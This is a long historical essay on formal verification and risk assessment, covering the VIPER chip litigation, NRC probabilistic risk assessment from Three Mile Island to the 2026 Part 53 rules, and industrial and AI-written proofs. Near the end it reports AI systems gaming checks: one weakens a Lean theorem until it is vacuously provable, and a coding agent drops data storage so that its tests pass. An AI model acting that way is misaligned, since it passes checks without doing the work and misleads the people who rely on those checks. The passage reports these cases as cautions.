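Charter Technologies held the commercial licence for VIPER. A magazine article forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) reports that RSRE received Cohn's findings in May 1988, but that Charter said it did not see them until mid-1989. By July 1990 an Australian company building railway signals around the chip was threatening to sue both Charter and the ministry. Marconi, which made the chips, had asked the ministry what it could guarantee, and the ministry had cancelled their meeting.

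In January 1991 Charter issued a writ against the ministry for negligent misrepresentation. It alleged that nobody had proved the design and that Charter had therefore wasted money and staff time. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 to cover the ministry's legal costs in case Charter lost. Charter stopped trading on 2 May 1991 and dropped the case, so no judge ruled on what "proven" meant. Its managing director blamed the losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts.

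In 1988 a defence minister expected VIPER to be in critical equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. By May 1991 none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used it. In Hansard (1991), another minister called the dispute a "debate among theoreticians" and said VIPER's makers had documented and tested it more rigorously than any rival.

The minister may have been right about the testing, but Charter's complaint was about the claim of proof. Both the researcher the ministry had paid to do the proofs and John Cullyer, the project's former chief scientist, disputed that claim. Cullyer agreed with the NASA review. Most of VIPER's critics supported formal verification but objected to claims that went beyond the evidence.

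### Defence Standard 00-55

On 5 April 1991, the UK Ministry of Defence issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which called for formal methods in safety-critical defence software. It accepted both formal proofs, with every step written out, and "rigorous arguments", which outline how such proofs would go. MacKenzie (1991) observed in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the VIPER controversy had exposed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" meant.

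Defence contractors had objected to a draft from 1989, saying that the tools were immature, too few engineers had the training, and the work would cost too much. Accepting rigorous arguments partly met these practical objections. VIPER's history suggests that the objections had some merit, since even a government laboratory with help from Cambridge had not finished the proof of a deliberately simple chip.

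### Hoare's reassessment

In 1996 Hoare gave a talk called *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He said that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect that unreliable programs would severely limit the size of software. Instead, systems with millions of lines of code were running every day, and MacKenzie had traced very few deaths to software errors.

Hoare attributed the reliability of software to practices that also worked in other kinds of engineering. Companies reviewed designs carefully and used tests partly to find out how well their programmers were working. They corrected errors in products already in use and over-engineered, for example by adding checks that caught a fault before it spread. Proof had played only a small direct part, but research on it had helped indirectly by giving programmers clearer ways to structure and think about their code.

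Most of these practices resemble what De Millo and colleagues recommended in 1979. Hoare in effect conceded their argument about cost, because most software had become good enough without proof. He did not concede that proof was impossible or useless, and still saw it as a guide to future improvements.

Hoare's evidence was weakest for systems that have to work the first time. About three months after his talk, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software had failed on a number too large to store in 16 bits. The code came from Ariane 4, where it had never caused a failure.

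## How risk assessment became part of reactor regulation, 1979 to 2026

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had ranked accidents of this type among the main causes of core melts. After the accident, regulators soon asked for more probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but they took almost 20 years to let plants use it to relax a safety requirement.

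### The accident at Three Mile Island

The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because workers had left valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it and then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water. Another instrument led them to think that the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

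Most of these steps matched something in the Reactor Safety Study:

| Three Mile Island | Reactor Safety Study |
|---|---|
| Main feedwater pumps stop | Routine upsets are a leading cause of core melts |
| Closed valves block all the backup pumps | Human error and common-cause failures matter more than regulators assumed |
| Relief valve sticks open | Small leaks matter more than a break in the largest pipe |
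| Operators cut back emergency cooling | Poorly covered |

The last step did the most damage and was the hardest to model. Risk analysts distinguish between failing to do something and doing something that makes an accident worse, and in 2003 Apostolakis still listed the second kind of error among the things PRA did not handle well. The study had also examined only two plants, neither with a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, so it had identified the type of accident but could not have shown that this plant was especially prone to it.

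The accident was weaker evidence about the study's overall estimate of how often cores would melt. If the rate was one melt in 17,000 reactor-years, as the study estimated, the chance of seeing one in the 659 reactor-years that the Lewis panel had counted was about 4%. That suggests the estimate was too low for the plants of the time, but a single accident is not enough to be sure. Little radioactive material escaped, which fits the study's finding that a core melt would usually do much less harm than people feared.

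After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny of Dartmouth College, recommended continuing studies of the probabilities and consequences of accidents to help find desirable changes to plants. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also called for quantitative risk assessment to supplement the fixed list of accidents. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), Rogovin's report noted that the methods had improved since 1975 but that the agency had been slow to use them. Even so, the NRC's first measures after the accident were deterministic.

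### Risk studies of individual plants

The owners of the Zion plant near Chicago and the Indian Point plant near New York City soon commissioned risk studies of their own. Because so many people lived near the plants, the NRC was considering whether to require extra equipment to limit the radioactive release from a melted core. The studies covered fires and earthquakes as well as equipment failures, and estimated the harm to the public. The owners used the results to argue that the extra equipment would add little safety. The NRC did not require it, and companies learned that PRA could save them money.

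The NRC also needed a standard to compare such results with. It published safety goals for a trial period in 1983 and made them final in 1986. One goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already faced. The commissioners advised caution in comparing plants with the goals, because the existing studies had used inconsistent methods and the uncertainties were large.

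NUREG-1050, a 1984 NRC review of probabilistic risk assessment, found that analysts were good at modelling accidents that began with equipment failures inside the plant, but less good at modelling earthquakes, fires and floods. Estimates of core-melt frequency were uncertain by about a factor of ten for internal causes. For external causes, the true value could be 10 to 30 times higher or lower than the estimate. The review added that nobody could check the results directly, because severe accidents were too rare.

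The studies were nonetheless finding faults that owners could fix cheaply. In 1985 the NRC said they had revealed weaknesses specific to individual plants, which owners had corrected with new procedures and minor design changes. A general rule could not have caught these weaknesses, so in 1988 the agency issued Generic Letter 88-20, which asked owners to examine every plant for them. The NRC strongly encouraged PRA but accepted other methods, and nearly every owner chose PRA. The first request left out fires and earthquakes, which the NRC added later.

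In 1990 the agency published NUREG-1150, which used better data and methods to assess five plants, including the two from the Reactor Safety Study. According to the Inspector General's history, its estimates ranged from one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 100,000. The 1975 figure of one in 17,000 falls inside that range. The agreement is some reassurance, but both studies used the same basic method, so an omission in one could easily recur in the other.

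### The 1995 policy statement

By 1991 NRC staff were using PRA often, and the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had complained about how they did it. The committee thought the method valuable but said that staff treated uncertainty inconsistently and disagreed on how pessimistic their assumptions should be. A working group spent two years on the problem and concluded that the staff needed better guidance, training, methods and data.

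The NRC answered with a policy statement in August 1995, which said that the agency should use PRA more "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the deterministic approach and support defence in depth, the practice of placing several layers of protection between the reactor core and the public. Engineers would keep their design-basis accidents, safety margins and backup systems. That probably made the policy easier to accept, because nobody had to concede that the old rules were wrong.

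The statement let staff use PRA to support a new requirement, provided the requirement met the NRC's existing test for imposing changes on plants that were already licensed. It also let them use PRA to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in existing requirements. The second use was the bigger change, but nobody had yet said how much extra risk the agency would tolerate.

### How Regulatory Guide 1.174 works

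The NRC answered that question in 1998 in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide covers changes to one plant's licence conditions, such as how often its staff must test a pump. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year:

| Increase in core damage frequency | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC will consider the change |
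| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally consider it |

The limits for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material early are ten times stricter. The plant must also comply with existing regulations or obtain an exemption, preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change.

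Suppose a plant tests its two backup cooling pumps every month, and the owner wants to test them every three months instead. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, and a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause. If faults develop at a steady rate between tests, the change makes each pump three times as likely to fail when needed. The chance that both fail rises from about 0.0001 to 0.0003.

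Suppose also that the plant needs these pumps once in ten years, and that the core is damaged in one in ten of the cases in which both fail. The added core damage frequency is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million per reactor-year

That puts the change in the middle row of the table, so the NRC would consider it if the plant's total was low enough. An analyst who ignored common-cause failures would get about 0.08 in a million, 25 times less, which would move the change to the top row. The treatment of common-cause failures that the Lewis panel had ridiculed in 1978 could now decide whether a plant got permission.

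Twenty changes that each add just under one in a million to the risk would together add almost one in 50,000, so the guide calls for owners to track the total effect of their changes.

### Apostolakis's three phases

Apostolakis, who served on the NRC's safety advisory committee, saw a pattern in how industries accept PRA:

1. Safety specialists are very sceptical.
2. They start to act on "negative" insights, which reveal ways to fail that nobody had noticed.
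3. They start to act on "positive" insights, which show that a requirement adds little or no safety and that they can relax it.

He dated the first phase in the US nuclear industry to 1975, the second to "a few years later" and the third to 1998. In 2003 he thought most foreign nuclear regulators were still in the second phase.

The record broadly supports the order of the phases. By 1978, plants had dealt with the faulty valve arrangement that the Reactor Safety Study had identified, and formal guidance on relaxing requirements came 20 years later. Saul Levine had used the study in 1975 to show that some regulations were too strict, so the delay was not due to a lack of such findings. Zion and Indian Point fit the scheme less well, because their owners used PRA in the early 1980s to avoid new requirements, which is closer to the third phase than to the second.

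Apostolakis attributes the progress to growing familiarity with the method. The Three Mile Island accident also contributed much to the move to the second phase, because afterward it was hard to argue that the study's ranking of accidents was useless.

Regulators also had a good reason to accept findings of weaknesses before findings that requirements were unnecessary. If an analyst discovers that a closed valve could disable every backup pump, an engineer can go and look at the valve, and the finding holds even if the estimate of total risk is wrong by a factor of ten. A finding that a test is unnecessary holds only if the analyst included every accident in which the test would matter. Acting on a mistaken finding of weakness wastes some money, while wrongly dropping a test removes a protection the plant needs. Regulators were therefore being careful when they waited, although a wait of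 20 years also left plants spending money on requirements of little value.

### Objections that remained

Engineers who had used deterministic methods for years often found the third phase difficult, and Apostolakis described it as a change of culture. From 2000 the NRC graded most inspection findings at reactors by how much they added to the core damage frequency, and the lowest grade covered increases below one in a million. Some inspectors also disliked this system, because a clear breach of a written rule could get the lowest grade after a long calculation. An NRC study supported the idea behind the grades, finding that only 1% of the design violations that plants reported in 1998 had any safety significance.

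The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the plant studies themselves in an August 2000 report, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade*. The report objected that the studies assumed plants met their design requirements, although owners reported many design faults every year. The 1% figure partly answers this objection, because it suggests that most such faults hardly affect the risk, but it covers only the faults that had been found. The report also objected that the NRC had set no minimum standard for the studies. That was correct, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers later issued a standard that required peer review by independent experts.

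In 1999 the risk analyst Vicki Bier named subjective judgement and the influence of organisations among the obstacles to the acceptance of PRA. Apostolakis replied to the first point that the uncertainty exists whether or not anybody calculates it, and that decisions improve when reviewers can see the estimates. That is a fair reply to people who would rely on unwritten judgement instead. He largely agreed with the critics on the second point. PRA does not include the effect of a plant's safety culture on its staff, and he thought it might never do so.

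A risk estimate based on normal maintenance does not describe a plant where managers have missed signs of damage for years, as happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio. By 2002, leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had let the plant run several weeks past the date by which it first wanted an inspection, partly because of a risk estimate.

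The NRC and plant owners have also sometimes produced estimates for the same problem that differ by more than a factor of ten, which is not surprising given the uncertainties in NUREG-1050. But the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 are a factor of ten apart, so the NRC can readily consider a change under one estimate and normally refuse it under the other. The estimates are most useful when they are far from a limit.

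### New licensing rules in 2026

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules suited to advanced reactors, many of which do not use ordinary water as a coolant. The draft rules, known as Part 53, appeared in October 2024 and would have required applicants to use PRA to help choose the accidents they designed against and to decide which equipment was important to safety. Under the older rules, applicants used PRA to confirm a design or were not formally required to use it.

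This time much of the resistance came from the nuclear industry and its supporters. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Comments on NRC's Rulemaking on the Part 53* (2025) called a systematic evaluation of risk "prudent and essential" but objected to making PRA compulsory. The alliance, which promotes new nuclear energy, argued that some applicants might not need PRA to show that their reactors were safe. It cited the NRC's approval of a construction permit for Kairos Power's Hermes reactor without a strict PRA. Hermes is a small test reactor, however, so its approval is weak evidence of what a large commercial plant needs.

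NRC staff had drafted an alternative, Framework B, that did not require PRA, but the commissioners had dropped it to keep the rule simple. Many of the 152 submissions on the draft asked for more flexibility. One commenter argued that new designs had too little operating experience for PRA to give useful results. The NRC (2026) replied that not knowing what could go wrong, how often, or with what consequences would be a fundamental obstacle to licensing a plant under any framework. This is a strong answer because drawing up a fixed list of accidents also requires knowing what can go wrong.

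The NRC conceded on the method, however. The final text, *Analysis requirements* in the eCFR (the online federal regulations), requires "a PRA, other SREs, or a combination thereof", where SREs are systematic risk evaluations. The NRC acknowledged that the alternatives to PRA were still under development. Applicants must update their analysis at least every five years. They must also analyse a set of design-basis accidents by deterministic methods, relying only on safety-related equipment and approved human actions to control them. The NRC refused to let applicants base the whole design on a single worst-case accident.

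On 25 March 2026, the NRC issued what it described as the first new set of reactor licensing regulations since 1989 (NRC, 2026). The rule took effect on 29 April and is optional, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Applicants who prefer the deterministic approach can still use the older rules.

Owners of existing plants had accepted PRA partly because it could free them from requirements. Developers of new reactors had no requirements to escape yet, and would have had to pay for a full study before they could build anything. Both groups were responding to PRA's effect on their costs, which does not show that either was wrong about PRA's accuracy.

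Relaxing requirements has since become an explicit aim of government policy. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad revision of its rules for existing and new reactors. The proposal carries out an executive order of May 2025 and is meant to remove outdated requirements and make more use of risk-informed approaches. Under a separate final NRC rule, developers can also show that a design is safe by drawing on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

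A letter to the NRC's chairman, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published on 18 September, supports risk-informed regulation but questions the scale of the changes. It cites 27 rulemakings under the executive order and expresses doubt that the agency has adequately evaluated their cumulative effect on safety. It asks the NRC to justify each requirement it has weakened or removed. Since 1998 the agency has expected similar justification from any plant owner who wants to change a licence on the basis of risk.

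## Who took up formal verification and who did not, 1994 to 2026

Reactor owners accepted risk assessment partly because it could save them money, and formal verification spread in much the same way. Most programmers kept relying on testing, as Tony Hoare observed in 1996, but some companies adopted mathematical methods after a costly failure, or once someone found a way to fit them into engineers' existing work.

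### Chip makers after the Pentium bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that Intel's new Pentium chip sometimes divided numbers wrongly. The chip worked out each answer a few bits at a time, using a table to choose the next digit. Five entries that should have held the number 2 held 0 instead. Most divisions never reached them, but some came out wrong:

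| 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.33382 |
| Pentium's answer | 1.33374 |

Intel calculated that about one random division in 9 billion would go wrong, and that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. Customers were not satisfied. IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, and in December Intel offered to replace it for anyone who asked. The bug cost the company $475 million.

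By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 27 billion correct random divisions to rule out an error that rare, whereas a proof covers every pair of numbers. Designers also have to find such errors before the chip exists, when they can test the design only in slow simulations.

In 1995 Intel's rival AMD commissioned a computer-checked proof of the division program for its K5 chip. Intel built teams to verify the arithmetic in its later designs. Its engineers reported in 2009 that formal verification had become the main check on the part of the Core i7 chip that carries out instructions, and that they had dropped the usual testing programme for that part. The work took about 20 person-years. Even at $500,000 each, that comes to $10 million, about 2% of what the Pentium bug had cost.

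Arithmetic also suited formal verification unusually well. An industry standard from 1985 already defined the correct result of a division down to the last bit, so the specification was settled. Chip makers reuse much of their arithmetic circuitry from one design to the next, and they cannot send customers a correction as easily as a software company can.

### How Amazon's engineers adopted TLA+

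Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, keeps copies of customers' data on many computers, any of which can fail at any moment. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers there began in 2011 to check their designs with TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. Leslie Lamport, who had answered the 1979 attack on program proofs, created TLA+.

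An engineer uses TLA+ to write down what the system must always do, the steps it can take and the failures it has to survive. A model checker then tries every possible order of events. Suppose a service saves a customer's file on computer A, tells the customer that the file is safe, and then copies it to computer B. The checker would soon try this order:

1. Computer A saves the file.
2. Computer A tells the customer that the file is safe.
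3. Computer A breaks down before making the copy.
4. Computer B takes over without the file.

DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in 2012, had a flaw that could lose data, but only after a sequence of at least 35 steps. Tim Rath, who had created the part with the flaw, had tested it with simulated network failures and written informal proofs, and other engineers had reviewed the design and the code. Nobody found the flaw until Rath learned TLA+ and ran its model checker on the design. Learning TLA+ and describing the design in it took him a couple of weeks.

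Newcombe and colleagues list results for six components of Amazon's services. S3 stores files, and EBS provides virtual disks:

| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 data redistribution | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB replication | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
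| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | More confidence, but missed a bug of a type the engineers had not checked for |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 | One bug, and confirmation that an optimisation was safe |

Chris Newcombe, who introduced the method at Amazon, at first ignored it because he shared the common view that formal methods worked only on tiny problems. He changed his mind when another researcher used a similar language to find serious bugs in Chord, a prize-winning design for sharing data between computers. Newcombe then tried to persuade his colleagues, but they had almost no spare time for it until DynamoDB gave them a reason to make time.

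After that success, the people promoting TLA+ at Amazon called their presentation "Debugging Designs" because engineers thought in terms of debugging, and described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". They initially avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", and did not mention that TLA stood for Temporal Logic of Actions. A team working on S3 asked for help immediately after the presentation. By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it.

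Newcombe and colleagues championed TLA+ and did not report how many teams considered it and decided against it. Their evidence is still strong, because the checker prints the exact sequence of events that causes each failure, so coworkers could follow it and see that the bug was real.

The method covered only part of the problem. Engineers usually asked how they could know that the finished code matched the design, and the answer was "we do not know." The specifications also did not help with failures in which slow servers cause customers' programs to repeat their requests, slowing the servers further.

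The 2015 article said that engineers at every level could get useful results from TLA+ in two to three weeks. Ten years later, Brooker, who had also co-written that article, and Desai reported in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers beyond the first teams struggled to become productive with it. The two accounts are compatible, since some of the first users had been keen enough to learn TLA+ in their own time.

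AWS responded with an easier language called P, which it has developed since 2019. In P, engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages, which is how most of them already think about their services. The S3 team used P to check a change that let every reader see the latest version of a file as soon as a customer saved it.

In 2023 the P team built a tool that checks a running system's logs against its specification. This partly answers the old question of whether the code matches the design, but the tool can check only what the system has done. AWS also proves properties of the code itself for a few security boundaries, such as the software that separates one customer's programs from another's.

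AWS also found that checking could make its services faster. By modelling Aurora, another database, engineers found a way to finish a transaction with 1.5 exchanges between computers instead of two, without losing any guarantee. Conservative engineers could try bolder designs because they could use the checker to find out whether a design broke a guarantee.

AWS had applied TLA+ to dozens of projects by 2023, according to slides by Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), a programme manager there. That is a modest number for a company of its size over more than ten years. Other firms have followed on a smaller scale. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a review of industrial uses, reports that Microsoft compared a TLA+ specification with the code of a security product and found six subtle bugs before release.

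### Facebook's Infer and the timing of warnings

In 2013 Facebook bought a start-up whose program analyser became Infer. Infer examines code without running it and looks for a fixed list of errors, such as the use of memory that does not exist. It uses mathematical logic, but programmers don't have to write a specification or a proof.

Infer's developers first ran it every night on all of Facebook's Android code. They picked out 20 to 30 of the problems it found and assigned them to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody fixed them, even though Infer's developers believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

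Infer's developers then ran it whenever a programmer submitted a change, and posted the warnings as comments in the code review. Programmers now fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported, although the analysis and the rate of false alarms had not changed. The developers explained that a programmer who got a warning from the nightly list had to stop other work and remember old code, and might not be the right person to fix it. During code review, the programmer was already thinking about the code and expecting comments.

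This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly list covered code that had been in use for some time, so its bugs may have mattered less than those in new code. Even so, someone who saw only the first trial could easily have concluded that Facebook's programmers rejected formal methods.

### Aviation and DO-333

Aircraft makers have to convince regulators that their software is safe, usually by following guidance called DO-178, which lists the objectives their evidence must meet. The 1992 version relied mainly on reviews and tests and gave little guidance on what a proof could replace. A company that proved its code correct might still have had to run all the usual tests, unless it persuaded the regulator to accept the proof instead. Airbus got regulators to accept proofs in place of tests for some of the software on its A380 airliner.

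In December 2011 the body that publishes the guidance, RTCA, issued a new version with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The supplement explains which objectives a company can meet by proof. A company can, for example, prove that a routine meets its detailed requirements instead of testing the routine on selected inputs. In return it has to:

- show that the method is sound, which means that it never confirms a property that could be false
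- justify every assumption behind the proof
- still test the complete software on the aircraft's computer.

DO-333 allows formal methods but does not require them, so a company can compare the costs and choose proof where it is cheaper than testing. The UK Ministry of Defence had called for formal methods in its 1991 standard, and contractors had objected to the cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken an approach similar to DO-333's in 1998, when it let plant owners use risk estimates to relax requirements.

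The supplement did not remove doubts immediately. *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) surveyed 31 people in US aerospace. Four complained that formal methods earned no credit towards certification, and three said that the certification authorities were reluctant to change. The Federal Aviation Administration had recognised the new guidance only in July 2013, two months before Davis presented the results.

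### What practitioners say

The 31 people in Davis's group were 14 experts, nine novices, five users and three managers of users. The Air Force paid for the survey, and 11 of the respondents worked for Davis's employer, Rockwell Collins. Eighteen of the 31 said their organisation had increased its use of formal methods in the previous five years.

The group gave 120 answers when asked what held the methods back. The most common was a lack of education, which 20 people mentioned. Seven answers were that decision makers saw no advantage over testing, and five were that formal analysis was too expensive or risky. Five people found the tools hard to use, and three of them named no other barrier.

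Between August 2017 and March 2019, 216 people answered an online questionnaire about formal methods. The organisers advertised it mainly on specialist channels and estimated that only 1% or 2% of the people they reached replied. Only 36 respondents had never applied a formal method in any industry. Respondents considered scaling up to large systems the hardest problem, followed by skills and education. Few were using the methods because a regulator wanted them to. In every industry, more people intended to use formal methods in future than had used them in the past, although people do not always act on such intentions.

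In 2020 Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, put 30 questions to 170 leading specialists, of whom 130 replied. About 64% called the effect of formal methods on industrial software development a partial success, 29% a partial failure and 3% a success. The experts could choose up to 12 reasons why industry did not use the methods more:

| Reason | Share of experts |
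|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods do not fit the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| The methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| The methods cost too much for no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |
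| The methods address the wrong problems | 7.7% |

The experts mostly blamed training, tools and habits, and few blamed the methods, as one would expect from people who had spent their careers on formal methods. About 38% also admitted that it was definitely or probably possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods, which carries more weight than their explanations.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* by Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025). They interviewed 30 people who prove that code meets its specification, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most interviewees were students or senior researchers, and 17 helped develop tools they used, but 27 of the interviews covered projects in industry.

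The complaints were familiar. Nineteen of the 29 said that verification demanded too much expertise. Ten mentioned the balance of costs and benefits, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two said that verification made most sense for critical software.

Brugger and colleagues also found problems that earlier studies had mostly neglected. Twelve interviewees described the work of keeping proofs up to date as the code changes. Eight complained that proofs sometimes failed after a tiny change elsewhere. Many concluded that it was best to verify code that had stopped changing, but they also advised starting verification early in a project, when the code changes most.

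Respondents to the online questionnaire had rated upkeep the least difficult problem on their list. The difference probably comes from the methods people used. A model checker repeats its search automatically after a change, so there is no proof to repair. Respondents who used theorem proving were among the most likely to find upkeep hard.

Ten interviewees wanted more automation, but nine described automated tools as black boxes. When such a tool fails, the user often cannot tell whether the program is wrong, the specification is wrong or the tool failed to find a proof. One user said that an overloaded tool could no longer prove even that "one plus one equals two".

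These four studies mainly reached people who already knew formal methods, many of whom had a professional interest in them. They are good evidence about what makes verification difficult, because these people had tried it. They are much weaker evidence about programmers who never tried it, or managers who considered it and decided that testing was enough. Infer's fix rates are more useful here because they show what ordinary programmers did.

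### Proofs written by AI systems

Eight of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees hoped that AI would write specifications and proofs for them. AI systems can now write very long proofs that a computer can check. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had used its AI model Claude to turn the theorem's proof into a form a computer could check. The original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify.

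The following month OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code for Lean, a widely used proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that OpenAI retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. This fits the idea that machine checking catches such mistakes, but three cases are weak evidence, because there was about a 17% chance that three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code.

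In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring the same change to software (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). He based this on the cost of proofs. In 2009 researchers verified seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed a 200,000-line proof that took 20 person-years, or about half a day of work for each line of code. Kleppmann argued that for most software, putting up with the bugs costs less than proving the code correct.

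That calculation changes if AI writes the proofs. An AI system can safely make mistakes while it looks for a proof, because the checker rejects every wrong attempt. Kleppmann also expected demand for proofs to grow, because companies would want to use AI-written code without human review. He expected verification to become mainstream in the foreseeable future, and suspected that the remaining obstacle would soon be culture.

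Programmers who discussed the prediction online objected that most programs have no formal specification to be proved against. They also argued that deciding what a program should do had always been the hard part of the job, that AI would not change this, and that most software can tolerate bugs. One programmer defended testing because a single failed test shows that a program is wrong, whereas a failed search for a proof does not.

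Less than a year later, Anthropic published the strongest evidence so far that formal verification now takes less labor. Its researchers worked with the verification company Theorem to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which would have taken 18,000 person-years at the pace of the seL4 project. The comparison is rough, since a machine may need many more lines than a person to prove the same thing.

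The researchers turned existing tests into statements for Claude to prove, which avoided writing specifications by hand. The tests came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feeds these libraries huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the tested parts will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system.

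A Russian summary, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed. This partly answers the 1979 objection that nobody had measured how well proofs find errors.

Anthropic sells AI models, and the work shows what a specialist team can do with one. Evidence that ordinary software teams now verify more code is thin, and most of it comes from companies with something to sell. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), a post by a security consultancy, says that formal methods are becoming more common in security reviews as AI tools improve. *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a company blog post, describes how developers of the Monad blockchain verified its critical parts and found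 bugs that a review by a strong AI model had missed. A bug in a blockchain can quickly lose its users a lot of money, so its developers already had a reason to pay for proofs.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report an example from everyday software in *The proof is in the spec*. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, asked Claude to describe part of the company's code in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short requests led to 16 sets of fixes. Some readers took this as a sign that anybody could now verify software, while others replied that nobody knew what the proofs had verified.

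### What cheaper proofs do not solve

Machine-written proofs weaken several of the old complaints about formal verification. Programmers no longer need years of training if a machine writes the proof, and upkeep should also become easier because the machine can write a new one when the code changes.

A checker can confirm only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that the difficult work has therefore moved to making sure that the mathematical model behaves like the real program and that the theorem states the property people want.

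AI systems often fail to write formal descriptions that match real code. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe in TLA+ how a program called Etcd keeps its copies of data consistent. Claude's description passed every check, but it closely resembled the one in the original research paper on the general technique and had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for grammar and about 46% for agreement with the real code. *TLA-Prover* (2026) also reports that general-purpose models are poor at writing TLA+. Models are improving quickly, so these scores may soon be out of date.

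Mistakes in the theorem are harder to notice because the proof still succeeds. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test in which AI systems translated mathematical statements into Lean. One statement was deliberately wrong:

- If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. The AI system added a condition that x must be a whole number. No whole number makes 3^x equal to 5, so the theorem covers no cases. In logic, a statement about no cases counts as true, so the false claim became provable. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original.

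Tolmach and Klaus sell the kind of expert help that seems necessary given these results, but other researchers produced the figures. The figures are evidence against Kleppmann's view that errors in translating a specification are a manageable risk, at least when people leave the translation to AI and do not check it.

An AI system rewarded for finishing a proof has a reason to weaken the theorem. Something similar has happened with ordinary tests. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store the data. The database passed all its tests, and it would also have passed formal verification if the specification had left out the same requirement.

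Verification is therefore easiest where somebody can state the goal briefly. Lorica's example is lean-zip, a compression program whose main property is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives you the original back. The Pentium's designers had a standard for division, and Anthropic's researchers only had to say that a program must not crash.

Most software has no single sentence that defines what it should do. An AI system might now prove a program like the French railway's payroll correct overnight, but only after somebody had written down every pay rate and rule precisely. They would have to redo part of that work whenever the railway changed its pay.

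## Prediction markets and probabilistic planning in companies and projects, 2000 to 2026

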